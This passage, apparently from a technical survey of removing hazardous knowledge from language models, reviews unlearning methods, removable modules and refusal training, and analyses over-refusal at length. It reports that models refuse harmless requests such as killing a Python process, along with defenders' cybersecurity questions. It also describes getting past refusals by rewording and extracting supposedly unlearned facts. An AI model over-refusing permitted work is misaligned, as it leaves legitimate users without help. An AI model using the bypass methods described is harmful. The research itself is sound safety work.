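It also tests more categories without making them finer, since the topics added later were about as broad as the first four. A test of granularity would divide one topic, for example by removing the model's ability to write stories about hostile aliens but not friendly ones. Both kinds of story involve spaceships, distant planets and visitors who don't understand human customs. If the module for hostile aliens had learned all of this, deleting it might also harm the model's stories about friendly aliens. If the core had learned it,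 the model would still have much of the knowledge needed to write about hostile aliens after the module was deleted.

Virology and immunology are more like those two kinds of alien story than like aliens and deadlines. An explanation of how an antibody recognises a virus belongs to both fields, and a model may learn about both from the same paragraph. Learning about aliens hardly helps a model write about a deadline, apart from the ordinary English that every other topic also teaches. A research paper can also cover several subjects, while each story has a single topic label.

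The test on real text doesn't fill this gap, because the researchers didn't separately measure a closely adjacent harmless subject for any of its four categories. The general web pages may have included immunology, but the researchers gave all the general text a single score, which might hardly have changed even if deleting the virology module had ruined the model's immunology. Other programming languages, which are close to Lisp, were also part of that score. The Wikipedia experiment, which found a substantial loss of adjacent knowledge, is therefore better evidence on this question, even though its model was smaller and had only one removable part.

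### Moving the boundary after training

Each module can be on or off, so *n* modules give 2ⁿ configurations. Four modules give 16, and ten give 1,024. A developer using filters would need a separate training run for each configuration, while GRAM produces them all in a single run.

Removable modules make some wrong category boundaries much easier to correct. Suppose that a developer divides virology into three modules, for the structure of viruses, their spread between hosts and laboratory methods. Each module can be kept or deleted, which gives eight configurations. After training, the developer can delete each module in turn and test the model on immunology and vaccine research. If removing the structure module does too much harm, the developer can restore it. If removing one module leaves too much of the target behind, the developer can remove a second. With enough modules, there would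 be too many combinations to test, but the developer could still measure the damage from each deletion separately before choosing a category.

A module can also be left partly on. When Roland and colleagues gradually increased a module's strength from zero, performance on its subject rose smoothly to about the baseline level, and performance on general text did not change. Partial strength is less useful for correcting a category's boundary, because running the virology module at half strength weakens the whole subject, including any harmless knowledge the module contains.

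Other mistakes still require another training run. If a module turns out to contain both vaccine research and the hazard, a developer can't divide it, although they can combine two modules by deleting both. Deleting a module also doesn't remove what the core has learned, either because a document had the wrong label or because the core was allowed to learn from some of the target text. Because combining categories is easier than dividing them, a developer who is unsure should start with narrower modules than seem necessary.

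Narrower modules have less text to learn from, and each module makes the model larger, by about 49 million parameters, or 6%, in the 800-million-parameter model. Closely related modules might also store duplicate facts. Because GRAM trains only one module at a time, a structure module and a laboratory module might each learn a fact that is relevant to both subjects and missing from the core. Deleting one module would then do less damage to the other subject, but the fact would remain in the model. Roland and colleagues tested only combinations of distantly related subjects, so they could not have observed this.

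*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much finer division, in which every Wikipedia article has its own set of neurons, chosen pseudo-randomly from a shared pool. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one article, facts that appeared only in that article largely disappeared, while facts that appeared in several articles survived. This protects common knowledge well. It helps less when the target is a dangerous method described in 30 articles, because the developer would have to find them all. Even after the developer deleted the neurons for all 30, the method might remain if the model had also stored it in the weights that every article shares.

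## Unlearning after training: what to forget and what to protect

A filter has to sort every document in the training data, while an unlearning method works only from the examples in the forget set and the retain set. Most of what the model knows is in neither set. Whether unlearning removes that knowledge depends largely on which set it resembles in the model's internal representations, so a bad choice of either set can cause the method to remove or keep the wrong knowledge.

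### How RMU uses the two sets

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside the WMDP benchmark, gives each set its own part of the loss. RMU disrupts the model's activations on forget-set text and holds them steady on retain-set text. The developer picks one layer of the model and trains the weights to reduce

L = L_forget + α × L_retain, where

- L_forget = average of |m(t) − c·u|² over the tokens t in the forget set
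- L_retain = average of |m(t) − m₀(t)|² over the tokens t in the retain set.

Here m(t) is the list of activations the edited model produces at the chosen layer for token t, and m₀(t) is the corresponding list from a frozen copy of the original model. The direction u is random, has length 1 and stays the same throughout. c sets how large the disrupted activations should be, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

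The forget term is smallest when every token in the forget set produces the same meaningless activations, c·u, which give later layers little usable information. An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a carefully chosen direction, but Li and colleagues found that the effect came from the size of the activations, so a random direction worked just as well. The retain term is smallest when activations on the retain set have not changed. RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, and Li and colleagues tried between 150 and 500 updates.

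### The WMDP experiment

For biology, the forget set was the research papers behind the benchmark's questions. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched a code-sharing site by keyword and had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail about attacks. They kept only passages rated 9 or 10.

The biology set was probably broader in practice than the cybersecurity set. Research papers usually begin with background, such as what a virus is and how it infects cells, and RMU's forget term applies to every token, including those in the background. The rating step for the cybersecurity set would have removed most such passages.

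Li and colleagues reported these scores in 2024 for three open-weight models before and after unlearning. Random guessing would give a score of 25%. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Test | Zephyr (7 billion parameters) | Yi (34 billion) | Mixtral (8 × 7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| Hazard-related cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
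| General exam (MMLU) | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

RMU removed most of the measured hazardous knowledge and lowered the general exam score only slightly, but that score averages 57 subjects, so a collapse in two of them barely changes it. The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr did much worse. The one that removed the most hazard-related biology still left the model scoring 43.8% on that material and lowered its general exam score by seven points.

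In Zephyr and Yi, RMU removed introductory virology, a harmless subject close to the target, more thoroughly than the target itself. Zephyr lost 97% of its advantage over guessing on the exam's introductory virology questions, compared with 84% on the hazard-related biology questions. Yi lost all of its advantage on the virology questions and 89% on the hazard-related ones. Only Mixtral kept a substantial part of its advantage in virology. In college biology, which is further from the target, the models lost between 2% and 11% of their advantage.

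Computer security lost somewhat less of its advantage than virology did in Zephyr and Yi, and its losses ranged from 40% to 64% across the three models. A more selective forget set may have helped, but the two subjects differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The damage was mostly limited to subjects close to those removed. Scores on hazard-related chemistry, which was in neither forget set, fell by about three points in Yi and hardly at all in the other two models. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove physics as a practice exercise, physics scores dropped sharply and maths scores changed little.

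### Why a closer retain set worked worse

Li and colleagues had prepared better-matched retain sets. For biology, they sampled papers from across the field, leaving out those in the forget set and any that keywords flagged as hazardous. For cybersecurity, they collected passages on subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development. But RMU worked better with Wikitext, so they used that instead and published the closer sets for others to try. They attribute this to the model relearning what it has just unlearned when the retain set is too similar to the forget set. They don't give figures comparing Wikitext with the closer sets.

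The formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose that a phrase appears equally often in both sets and originally produces the activations h. The forget term is smallest at c·u and the retain term at h, so the best compromise is

m = (c·u + α·h) / (1 + α).

Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr. At that value, the shared phrase's activations move less than a thousandth of the way from h to c·u, so the model processes the phrase almost as before. A phrase that appears only in the forget set isn't protected this way. Lowering α would let the shared phrase's activations move further but would also weaken the protection of ordinary text.

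In this simplified case, RMU's retain term can keep the model from forgetting a fact if the text containing it is similar enough to something in the retain set. "Relearning" isn't quite the right word for this, because the retain term doesn't train the model to predict text and so can't teach it a fact it has already lost.

Other unlearning methods do train on the retain set in the ordinary way, which makes relearning a danger. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) took models that had unlearned the WMDP material, trained them a little further on harmless text, and measured how much of the original model's answers to hazard-related questions reappeared, on a scale from 0 to 1. After unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, the score was 0.12. It rose to 0.31 after training on text loosely related to the hazard, to 0.17 after general college biology, and to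 0.15 after meaningless filler text. None of the text contained the answers. The filler result suggests that some of the increase came from the model recovering its ability to write coherently, but related text raised the score much more.

A developer therefore has to choose between a retain set close to the target, which preserves some of the target, and one far from it, which leaves the nearest harmless knowledge unprotected. Wikitext contains little of the vocabulary of a virology course, which may be why RMU damaged that subject so badly. Even the biology set that Li and colleagues put aside might not have helped much, because they had used keywords to filter out hazardous topics, and that would also remove many of the harmless papers closest to the hazard.

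### When one document contains both kinds of knowledge

The dilemma is worse when the same fact belongs in both the set to forget and the set to protect. A paper on a dangerous laboratory method may also explain how the immune system responds to the virus involved, which textbooks also explain. DUSK, a benchmark from Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), tests whether unlearning can remove a document without removing the facts it shares with other documents.

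The researchers invented 120 professors and described them in five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty appeared in all five documents, and each document also had 12 of its own. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned all five documents and then had to unlearn the first, which meant forgetting the 12 professors found only there and keeping the 60 shared ones.

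For comparison, another copy of the model learned only the other four documents. The scores below measure how closely the models' answers match the correct ones, out of 100. They cover four of the nine unlearning methods.

| Model | Facts unique to the removed document | Shared facts | Facts unique to the other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Trained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
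| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the other documents | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Negative preference optimization (a gentler relative of gradient ascent) | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

A model trained without the document learns almost all the shared facts and almost none of the unique ones, so the task is possible. None of the unlearning methods came close to this result. RMU kept more of the shared facts than any other method, but it also kept about two thirds of what it was supposed to remove. Adding the other documents as a retain set did not solve the problem, even though they contained every shared fact.

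Jeung and colleagues stopped each method once its score on the other documents' unique facts fell below 70, so the losses in the last column partly reflect the test's design. Some methods also fell far below that limit. More importantly, most methods lost a larger share of the shared facts than of facts found only in the other documents, so a shared fact's presence in the retain set did not fully offset its presence in the forget set.

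Questions can also mix the two kinds of knowledge. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine made from a toxin that could also be used as a weapon, so it is unclear which set the question belongs to.

Hu and colleagues tested a cruder kind of mixture by joining a question about the target to an unrelated harmless one. After the model unlearned WMDP by gradient ascent, its answers to the harmless questions alone scored 0.23 for overlap with the original model's answers. When the same questions followed one about the target, the score fell to 0.06. In one example, a model that could still explain Euler's theorem when asked about it alone produced only broken text when a question about a virus came first. These scores probably exaggerate the damage, because the original model would also have had to divide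 its answer between two questions, and they don't report its score on the joined questions.

Their other test avoids that problem. It replaced one wrong answer in ordinary exam questions, on subjects such as algebra, with a term that appears often in the forget set. A model unlearned with RMU fell from about 61% accuracy to 50%, while most of the other methods left accuracy about the same. RMU seems to have made the model break down when it encounters certain words, whatever the question is about. If so, the category it removed was closer to "text that contains these terms" than to "knowledge useful for an attack".

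### Pairing harmful and harmless uses

If vocabulary is a poor guide to harm, a developer might do better with pairs of examples that share a subject but differ in use. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built 2,583 such pairs covering 68 dual-use concepts. They took the harmful examples from an existing collection of dangerous requests and answers. For each one, they used GPT-5 to write a harmless request on the same concept and an answer of similar length and detail.

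Kale and Harris first trained models on both halves and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful one. Their main score is

separation = usefulness on harmless requests − harmfulness on harmful requests,

with another language model judging both. All four unlearning methods fell well short of a model that had trained only on the harmless half. The results also depended more on the concept and the model than on the method, which suggests that the choice of what to remove matters at least as much as how to remove it.

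Kale and Harris combined gradient ascent on the harmful answers with ordinary training on the harmless ones, so the retain set matched the forget set about as closely as possible. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, overlap with the harmful reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.12. Overlap with the harmless ones fell from 0.70 to 0.09, which was below the 0.18 measured before the model saw either set. In a version with 32 billion parameters, overlap with the harmless answers fell from 0.68 to 0.12. These figures don't measure usefulness directly, because an answer can be good without using the reference's words, but they give no sign that the method removed the harmful answers selectively.

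The concepts in *ConceptGuard* are also very broad. The largest, "cybersecurity", has 302 pairs, and the annotators merged rare, narrow concepts into wider ones. A harmless request about cybersecurity may have little in common with the harmful request it is paired with. In that case, it is easier to preserve than the work closest to the hazard.

### Giving the nearest examples more protection

Most methods treat every example in the retain set alike, although some are much more likely to be damaged than others. In the *PreUnlearn* experiments, text on the same topic as the forget set was damaged more than text on other topics, though less than the forget set itself. Su and colleagues found this order on average with both models and all three methods they tested. The amount of damage depended on the method. Gradient ascent without a retain set raised perplexity on the forgotten text to almost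 13 times its original level in one model, while the other two methods never raised it to more than 1.65 times. Even with the same settings, forgetting some topics did more damage than forgetting others, and some topics were more easily damaged.

In October 2026, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, used this pattern to decide what to protect. Their targets were facts about famous people, such as the title of Stephen King's first novel. They measured how far each retained example was from the forget set in the model's activations and found that the nearest examples deteriorated most. They then made the nearest examples appear more often in training, giving each one the weight

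w = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − rank / K),

where the nearest example has rank 1, K is the number of examples that get extra protection, and β sets how much they get. If K is 200 and β is 2, for example, the nearest example appears about three times as often as a distant one, the hundredth nearest twice as often, and everything from the two-hundredth on at the normal rate. The developer has to measure the distances only once, because the ranking hardly changed during unlearning.

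Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for refusing questions about the target and penalising it for producing the words that conveyed the fact. They tested the weighting with two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table shows scores without and with the weighting, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Original model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring facts (higher is better) | 87.6 | 61.6 → 67.7 | 65.3 → 71.1 |
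| Target facts, average of three tests (lower is better) | 76.9 | 24.0 → 23.7 | 22.1 → 22.6 |
| Target facts, using prompts designed to extract them (lower is better) | 74.7 | 26.8 → 32.5 | 31.5 → 34.0 |

The weighting restored about a quarter of the lost neighbouring knowledge, and the average score on the target barely changed. But with both algorithms, prompts designed to extract the target worked better afterwards. This may be a mild form of the problem Li and colleagues had, where protecting the neighbours also protects some of the target.

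Reinforcing related material could be a more serious problem when the knowledge being removed is hazardous. Facts about other horror novelists do not reveal the title of King's first book, so they are fairly safe to reinforce. But the harmless papers closest to a dangerous method may explain most of its steps, and a developer who gave those papers three times the usual weight could be preserving the hazardous knowledge.

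### Changing only what harmless requests do not use

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, which Ronchetti introduced in October 2026, uses harmless requests to identify which parts of the model to leave alone, then unlearns the target by changing only the other parts. It does not balance the two sets against each other.

The method starts by running the harmless requests through the model and recording the activations h that enter a layer. It finds the directions that account for most of their size, say 95%, and collects them as the columns of a matrix V. Every change ΔW to the layer's weights then passes through a filter:

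P = I − VVᵀ, and the new weights are W + ΔW·P.

I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, so P removes whatever lies along the protected directions. If h lies entirely along them, P·h = 0 and the layer's output is the same as before. In the last quarter of the layers, the protected directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average.

The other 92% of dimensions carry only 5% of the harmless activity, so their number can overstate the room left for unlearning. If a harmful request mostly uses the same directions as a harmless one, the filter blocks most of the change that would have disrupted the harmful request. Removing a shared direction from a gradient weakens unlearning in the same way.

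Ronchetti tested two versions on four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One trains a small set of additional weights by gradient ascent. The other calculates the change in a single step, without training. The target was the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and the harmless requests came from *ConceptGuard*. At the 95% setting, the scores were:

| Model | Hazard-related questions: before | Trained version | One-step version | General exam: before | Trained version | One-step version |
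|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 41.1% | 40.6% | 39.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Qwen | 49.3% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 73.9% | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| SmolLM | 42.7% | 42.1% | 41.6% | 58.0% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| Granite | 38.4% | 28.1% | 31.5% | 52.4% | 32.3% | 41.1% |

The best result on Gemma, a fall from 41.1% to 39.1%, removed only about an eighth of the model's advantage over guessing. On Granite, the trained version was hardly selective. It removed 77% of the advantage on hazard-related questions and 73% on the general exam.

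The method did change how some models respond to open requests. With the trained version of the method, Qwen complied with 3.9% of harmful requests, down from 22.5%, and still answered every harmless one. SmolLM, which had almost never refused harmful requests, did not start refusing them. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusals it already tends to give and does not erase the underlying facts.

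The score for harmless requests counts how many the model answers without refusing, whether or not the answers are right. Granite complied with 99.8% of harmless requests even after losing most of its measured general knowledge. A vaccine researcher would get a reply from such a model, but the reply might not be useful.

The harmless requests may not have been close enough to the target either. Ronchetti unlearned passages about cyberattacks, but only about 12% of the pairs in *ConceptGuard* are labeled "cybersecurity", and many of the others concern subjects such as disinformation. Harmless requests matched to the passages would be a fairer test of the idea. They might protect defensive work better, but they would probably also protect more directions that the hazardous knowledge depends on.

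### Building the two sets

None of these methods lets a developer skip the work of choosing good examples. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Write the test questions first. For each question about the target, add a harmless one that a legitimate user might ask about the same material, and keep both out of the forget and retain sets.
2. Collect the forget set as passages instead of whole documents. Leave out background that also appears in textbooks or other harmless sources, since DUSK suggests that a retain set won't reliably protect facts that appear in both.
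3. Build the retain set in layers: general text, the wider field, and the harmless work nearest the target. Rank the nearest examples by their distance from the forget set in the model's activations.
4. Check whether the nearest layer reteaches the target. Unlearn the target in a copy of the model, train the copy briefly on that layer, and ask it the target questions. If the score rises much more than it does after training on unrelated text, find the passages responsible and take them out.
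5. Run a short trial with extra weight on the nearest examples that passed the check. Change one set at a time so that the effect of each change is clear.

The trial can show which set is at fault:

| Problem | What the developer would see |
|---|---|
| Forget set too broad | Harmless questions fail along with the target, and passages in the forget set contain their answers. |
| Forget set too narrow | The model fails on the passages it was trained to forget but still answers other questions about the target. |
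| Retain set too broad | Scores on the target stop falling, or prompts designed to extract the target start to work again. |
| Retain set too narrow | General scores hold up while the nearest subjects collapse, or a harmless question fails because it contains a term from the forget set. |

Some of these signs have more than one possible cause. If virology scores collapse, for instance, the forget set may contain too much virology or the retain set too little. The developer can first remove introductory virology from the forget set, then add some to the retain set, testing after each change. If virology scores recover while scores on the target stay low, the sets were the problem. If both recover together after every change, the method can't separate the two in that model, and the developer has to choose between losing virology and leaving the hazard in place.

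## Refusal training and its spread to harmless requests

A developer who leaves a hazard in the model can still train the model to decline questions about it. The training data resembles the forget and retain sets of unlearning. One set pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the other pairs harmless requests with ordinary answers. Training then reduces

L = α × (loss on the refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on the ordinary answers),

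where α sets how much weight the refusals get.

The developer usually has a written policy too, but in this kind of training the model learns from the examples, not the policy. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) write the policy as a function T(x), which is 1 for requests to refuse and 0 for all others. B(x) is the probability that the trained model refuses request x. The examples shape B directly only at the prompts in the training data. For other requests, B depends on which requests the model processes in similar ways.

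*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request. Sometimes the model declines because the policy forbids something harmless. This is over-inclusion, and the developer can fix it by rewriting the policy. More often, the policy allows the request but the model declines it anyway, which is spillover.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, traced this spillover to the gradients. When a model trains on refusing prompt x, the effect on another prompt x′ is roughly

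increase in the chance of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x),

where K measures how similarly the model's outputs on the two prompts depend on its weights. It is closely related to the dot product that predicts damage in unlearning. The researchers found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that merely look dangerous, and that it hardly changed during training. Ordinary refusal training therefore did little to teach the models the difference. Only about 5% of their training examples were refusals, but the three models still declined between 21% and 34% of the safe prompts in a standard test.

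### XSTest

The test XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Others cover figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts, most made by changing a few words of a safe one, such as replacing the Python process with a person.

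The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. A Mistral model came close to this in 2023, fully refusing only 0.8% of the safe prompts but also only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. After the researchers added a safety instruction, it refused 87.5% of the unsafe prompts and 9.6% of the safe ones. Llama 2 with its original instructions was the most cautious model they tried, fully refusing 38% of the safe prompts.

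Röttger and colleagues attribute most of these errors to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to a word such as "kill" and ignores the rest of the sentence. They also warn that the test can reveal a weakness but can't prove that a model is good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in general. This matters more now, because *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic over-refusal tests are close to saturated on six current models. XSTest is still useful in training experiments, where researchers can compare the same model before and after a change.

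### What models pick up from refused examples

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied which features of a refused prompt a model learns to refuse. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts while keeping everything else, and they call what remains a "refusal trigger". For example, a request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a question about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. GPT-4o then wrote three versions of each trigger, each further from the original than the last. The final version of the filing cabinet question was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

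The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused these harmless requests. The researchers chose a version that had already lost most of its tendency to refuse, so nearly all the refusals come from the training they gave it.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals and ordinary answers | Trained on refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt without the harmful intent | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
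| Same content in different words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Any number of details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

Rewording the requests had almost no effect on how often the model refused them, but removing some of their content made refusals less frequent. In this experiment, the model seems to have learned to refuse the harmless objects and actions in the training prompts, not just the words used for them. Requests that keep less of the original content are also vaguer, which may make them look safer, but the untrained model refused them only slightly less often.

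Single words can matter too, as Kim and Kim showed in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). They divided the usual response to a harmful prompt into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They trained five versions of a Llama model on the same 256 harmful prompts. In each version, only the 51 or so responses to prompts containing one chosen word began with a refusal statement. The other responses to harmful prompts gave only the rationale. Kim and Kim tested every version on 50 harmless questions for each word.

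| Word in the harmless question | Answered, no refusal statements in training | Answered, statements attached to this word | Answered, statements attached to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For every word, the model that answered least often was the one whose refusal statements were attached to that word. The models differed only in where the statements appeared, so this is good evidence that the placement caused the difference. The effects for individual words are less certain, because the drop for "kill" amounts to three questions out of 50, and most of the drop for "money" occurred regardless of which word had the statements.

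The results of the two experiments are consistent if a model learns to refuse based on whatever separates the refused examples from the answered ones. This could be a single word, or objects and actions that the refused prompts share and the ordinary examples never mention. A developer who collects refused prompts about viruses and takes all the harmless examples from cooking and travel has in effect chosen "viruses" as the category, regardless of the policy's wording.

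### Refusing only part of a subject

López-Ávila and colleagues tried to make a model refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 harmful political prompts paired with refusals. The model had written most of the refusals itself, under instructions to refuse.

Training on the harmful prompts alone raised the refusal rate for such requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. The model also became safer on subjects it had not trained on. On three broad tests of harmful requests, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%.

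The fall in unsafe answers could mean that the model learned something general about harm from the political examples, or that it became more likely to refuse anything that looks risky. The broad tests can't distinguish between these explanations because they contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. The XSTest result shows that the model did become much more likely to refuse, but not how much of the improvement this explains.

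A better check is whether the model stays safe once it stops refusing harmless requests. López-Ávila and colleagues trained other versions on harmless prompts with ordinary answers as well as refusals. One of these refused only 3% of XSTest's safe prompts, but gave unsafe answers to 20.6% of the harmful requests in the broad tests, which left about a fifth of the original improvement. This suggests that most of the apparent gain in safety was over-refusal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the versions also differed in how the researchers had produced the refusals, and the harmless examples may have weakened some real ability to recognise harm.

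The researchers also tried harmless examples matched to the harmful ones. Each pair keeps the same topic and changes what the user wants. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for an argument that its enforcement was malicious. They added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs:

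| Test | Without matched examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless half of the pairs, refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful half of the pairs, refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |

The matched examples helped the model separate harmful from harmless requests much more accurately, with a small downside. But examples about topics such as refugee policy apparently don't teach a model to answer unrelated harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process. In a separate comparison, where the training data already included general harmless prompts, adding matched examples left XSTest refusals at 13.2% and barely changed the share of unsafe answers.

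To reduce that kind of error, López-Ávila and colleagues added almost 12,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous, and refusals on XSTest fell. But many of these prompts are of the same types as XSTest's, so the improvement may be smaller on other types of harmless prompts.

### Comparing the remedies

Xue and colleagues used their refusal triggers as harmless training examples, each with an ordinary answer, and 248 of them worked better than about 22,000 general examples. Refusals of everyday requests fell from 57% to 21%, and refusals of school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%. In one test, the model trained with triggers answered 8% of the harmful requests, compared with 1.4% for the model trained with general examples and 86% before training. When the researchers removed details from the triggers, refusals of everyday requests rose again to between 55% and 60%, so the examples evidently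 have to be close to the refused prompts.

The general examples may be an unusually weak comparison, since a model that refuses 96% of maths problems is useless. Lu and colleagues trained models on a similar mixture, and those models kept their general abilities. After training with the triggers, the model also refused 59% of the prompts in a harder over-refusal test, up from 17%.

Lu and colleagues used contrasting examples before any refusal training. They trained a middle layer of the model to represent 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous differently from 500 harmful ones. This lowered K, so later refusal training spread less to harmless requests. On a test that shared no prompts with the training data, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 71% of the harmless requests, compared with 34% after refusal training alone and 53% when the same harmless prompts were simply added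 to the refusal training. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts hardly changed.

This resembles the finding in unlearning that separating subjects in advance reduces the damage. The extra stage also lowered a Llama model's score on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%. Lu and colleagues expected some loss of knowledge, because nothing in the extra stage protects the facts the model has stored.

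**Rewording.** Users can sometimes get past a false refusal by rewording the request, without retraining the model. But Xue and colleagues' results suggest that changing the words alone may not be enough, and a user who drops the details may get an answer to a different question. Rewording also helps attackers. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used two wordings to ask OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. The model answered one version in full and refused the other.

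Explaining a legitimate purpose can even make a model more likely to refuse. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students who were defending computer systems in a competition. Three models released in 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned permission or the competition, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those mentions from the first group, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a similar effect when users state their legal authority. Attackers often invent such credentials, so the models may have learned to refuse more often when a request includes them.

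Kim and Kim removed the refusal statements from the training data and kept only the rationales. The Llama model then answered 71% of XSTest's safe prompts instead of 39%, and 80% when each rationale named the specific harmful action. It also answered harmful prompts slightly more often, with the share rising from 2% to 6% on one test.

Much of the problem seems to come from repeating a fixed opening. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the model answered only 44% of the safe prompts, although the phrase is not a refusal. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 55%. This remedy takes little work, since the developer can keep the same harmful prompts and edit only the responses.

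OpenAI went further with "safe-completions", which Yuan and colleagues describe. This training judges the model's answer instead of the user's request. Each answer earns the reward

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer has s = 0 and earns nothing. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it earns little. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, and would earn 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to answer the harmless part of a request.

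In a controlled comparison on 620 prompts related to biological risk, this training matched refusal training on safety and raised helpfulness by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with only safety advice scores 2, so part of the gain may come from more informative refusals rather than more answers.

Other work improves how models refuse without changing which requests they refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, trained a model to respond to requests about subjects such as self-harm and drugs with supportive refusals and sources of help. It learned to do so almost every time, but its replies became less relevant and the training generalised poorly to other subjects. Kinder refusals are better for people in distress, but they still leave a vaccine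 researcher without an answer.

Contrasting examples seem the best starting point, because no other remedy here teaches a model to distinguish a particular kind of request it should refuse from similar ones it should answer. Varying or removing the fixed refusal statement takes little effort and should combine well with them, while rewording is at most a temporary fix.

### How wide a margin to leave

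Röttger and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to tolerate false refusals if this makes a model much safer, since a false refusal makes the model less useful but doesn't obviously cause harm. For instance, refusing to describe a massacre for a television script might be worthwhile if it stops users from getting real instructions by presenting their requests as fiction.

The results for the political pairs allow a rough calculation. Without the matched examples, the model had a wider margin. It refused 28.8 more of every 100 harmless requests near the line, and 4.2 more of every 100 harmful ones. If a share p of the requests near the line is harmful, the wider margin is worth having when

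(harm of one harmful answer) / (cost of one false refusal) > (28.8 / 4.2) × (1 − p) / p.

If one request in 1,000 were harmful (an invented figure), the right-hand side would be about 6,900, so the margin would be worthwhile only if preventing one harmful answer justified about 6,900 false refusals. Few people would accept that many to prevent a manipulative political essay, but many would to prevent an answer that could help someone start an epidemic.

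The calculation favours wide margins too much because it counts every refused attacker as stopped, although attackers can reword the request or use another model. It also treats all false refusals as equally harmful, although they fall mostly on people whose work is close to the hazard. In Campbell and colleagues' data, the models refused or vaguely answered 12.2% of all the students' requests, but 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. A defender who gets no help during an attack may suffer real harm, contrary to what Röttger and colleagues assume.

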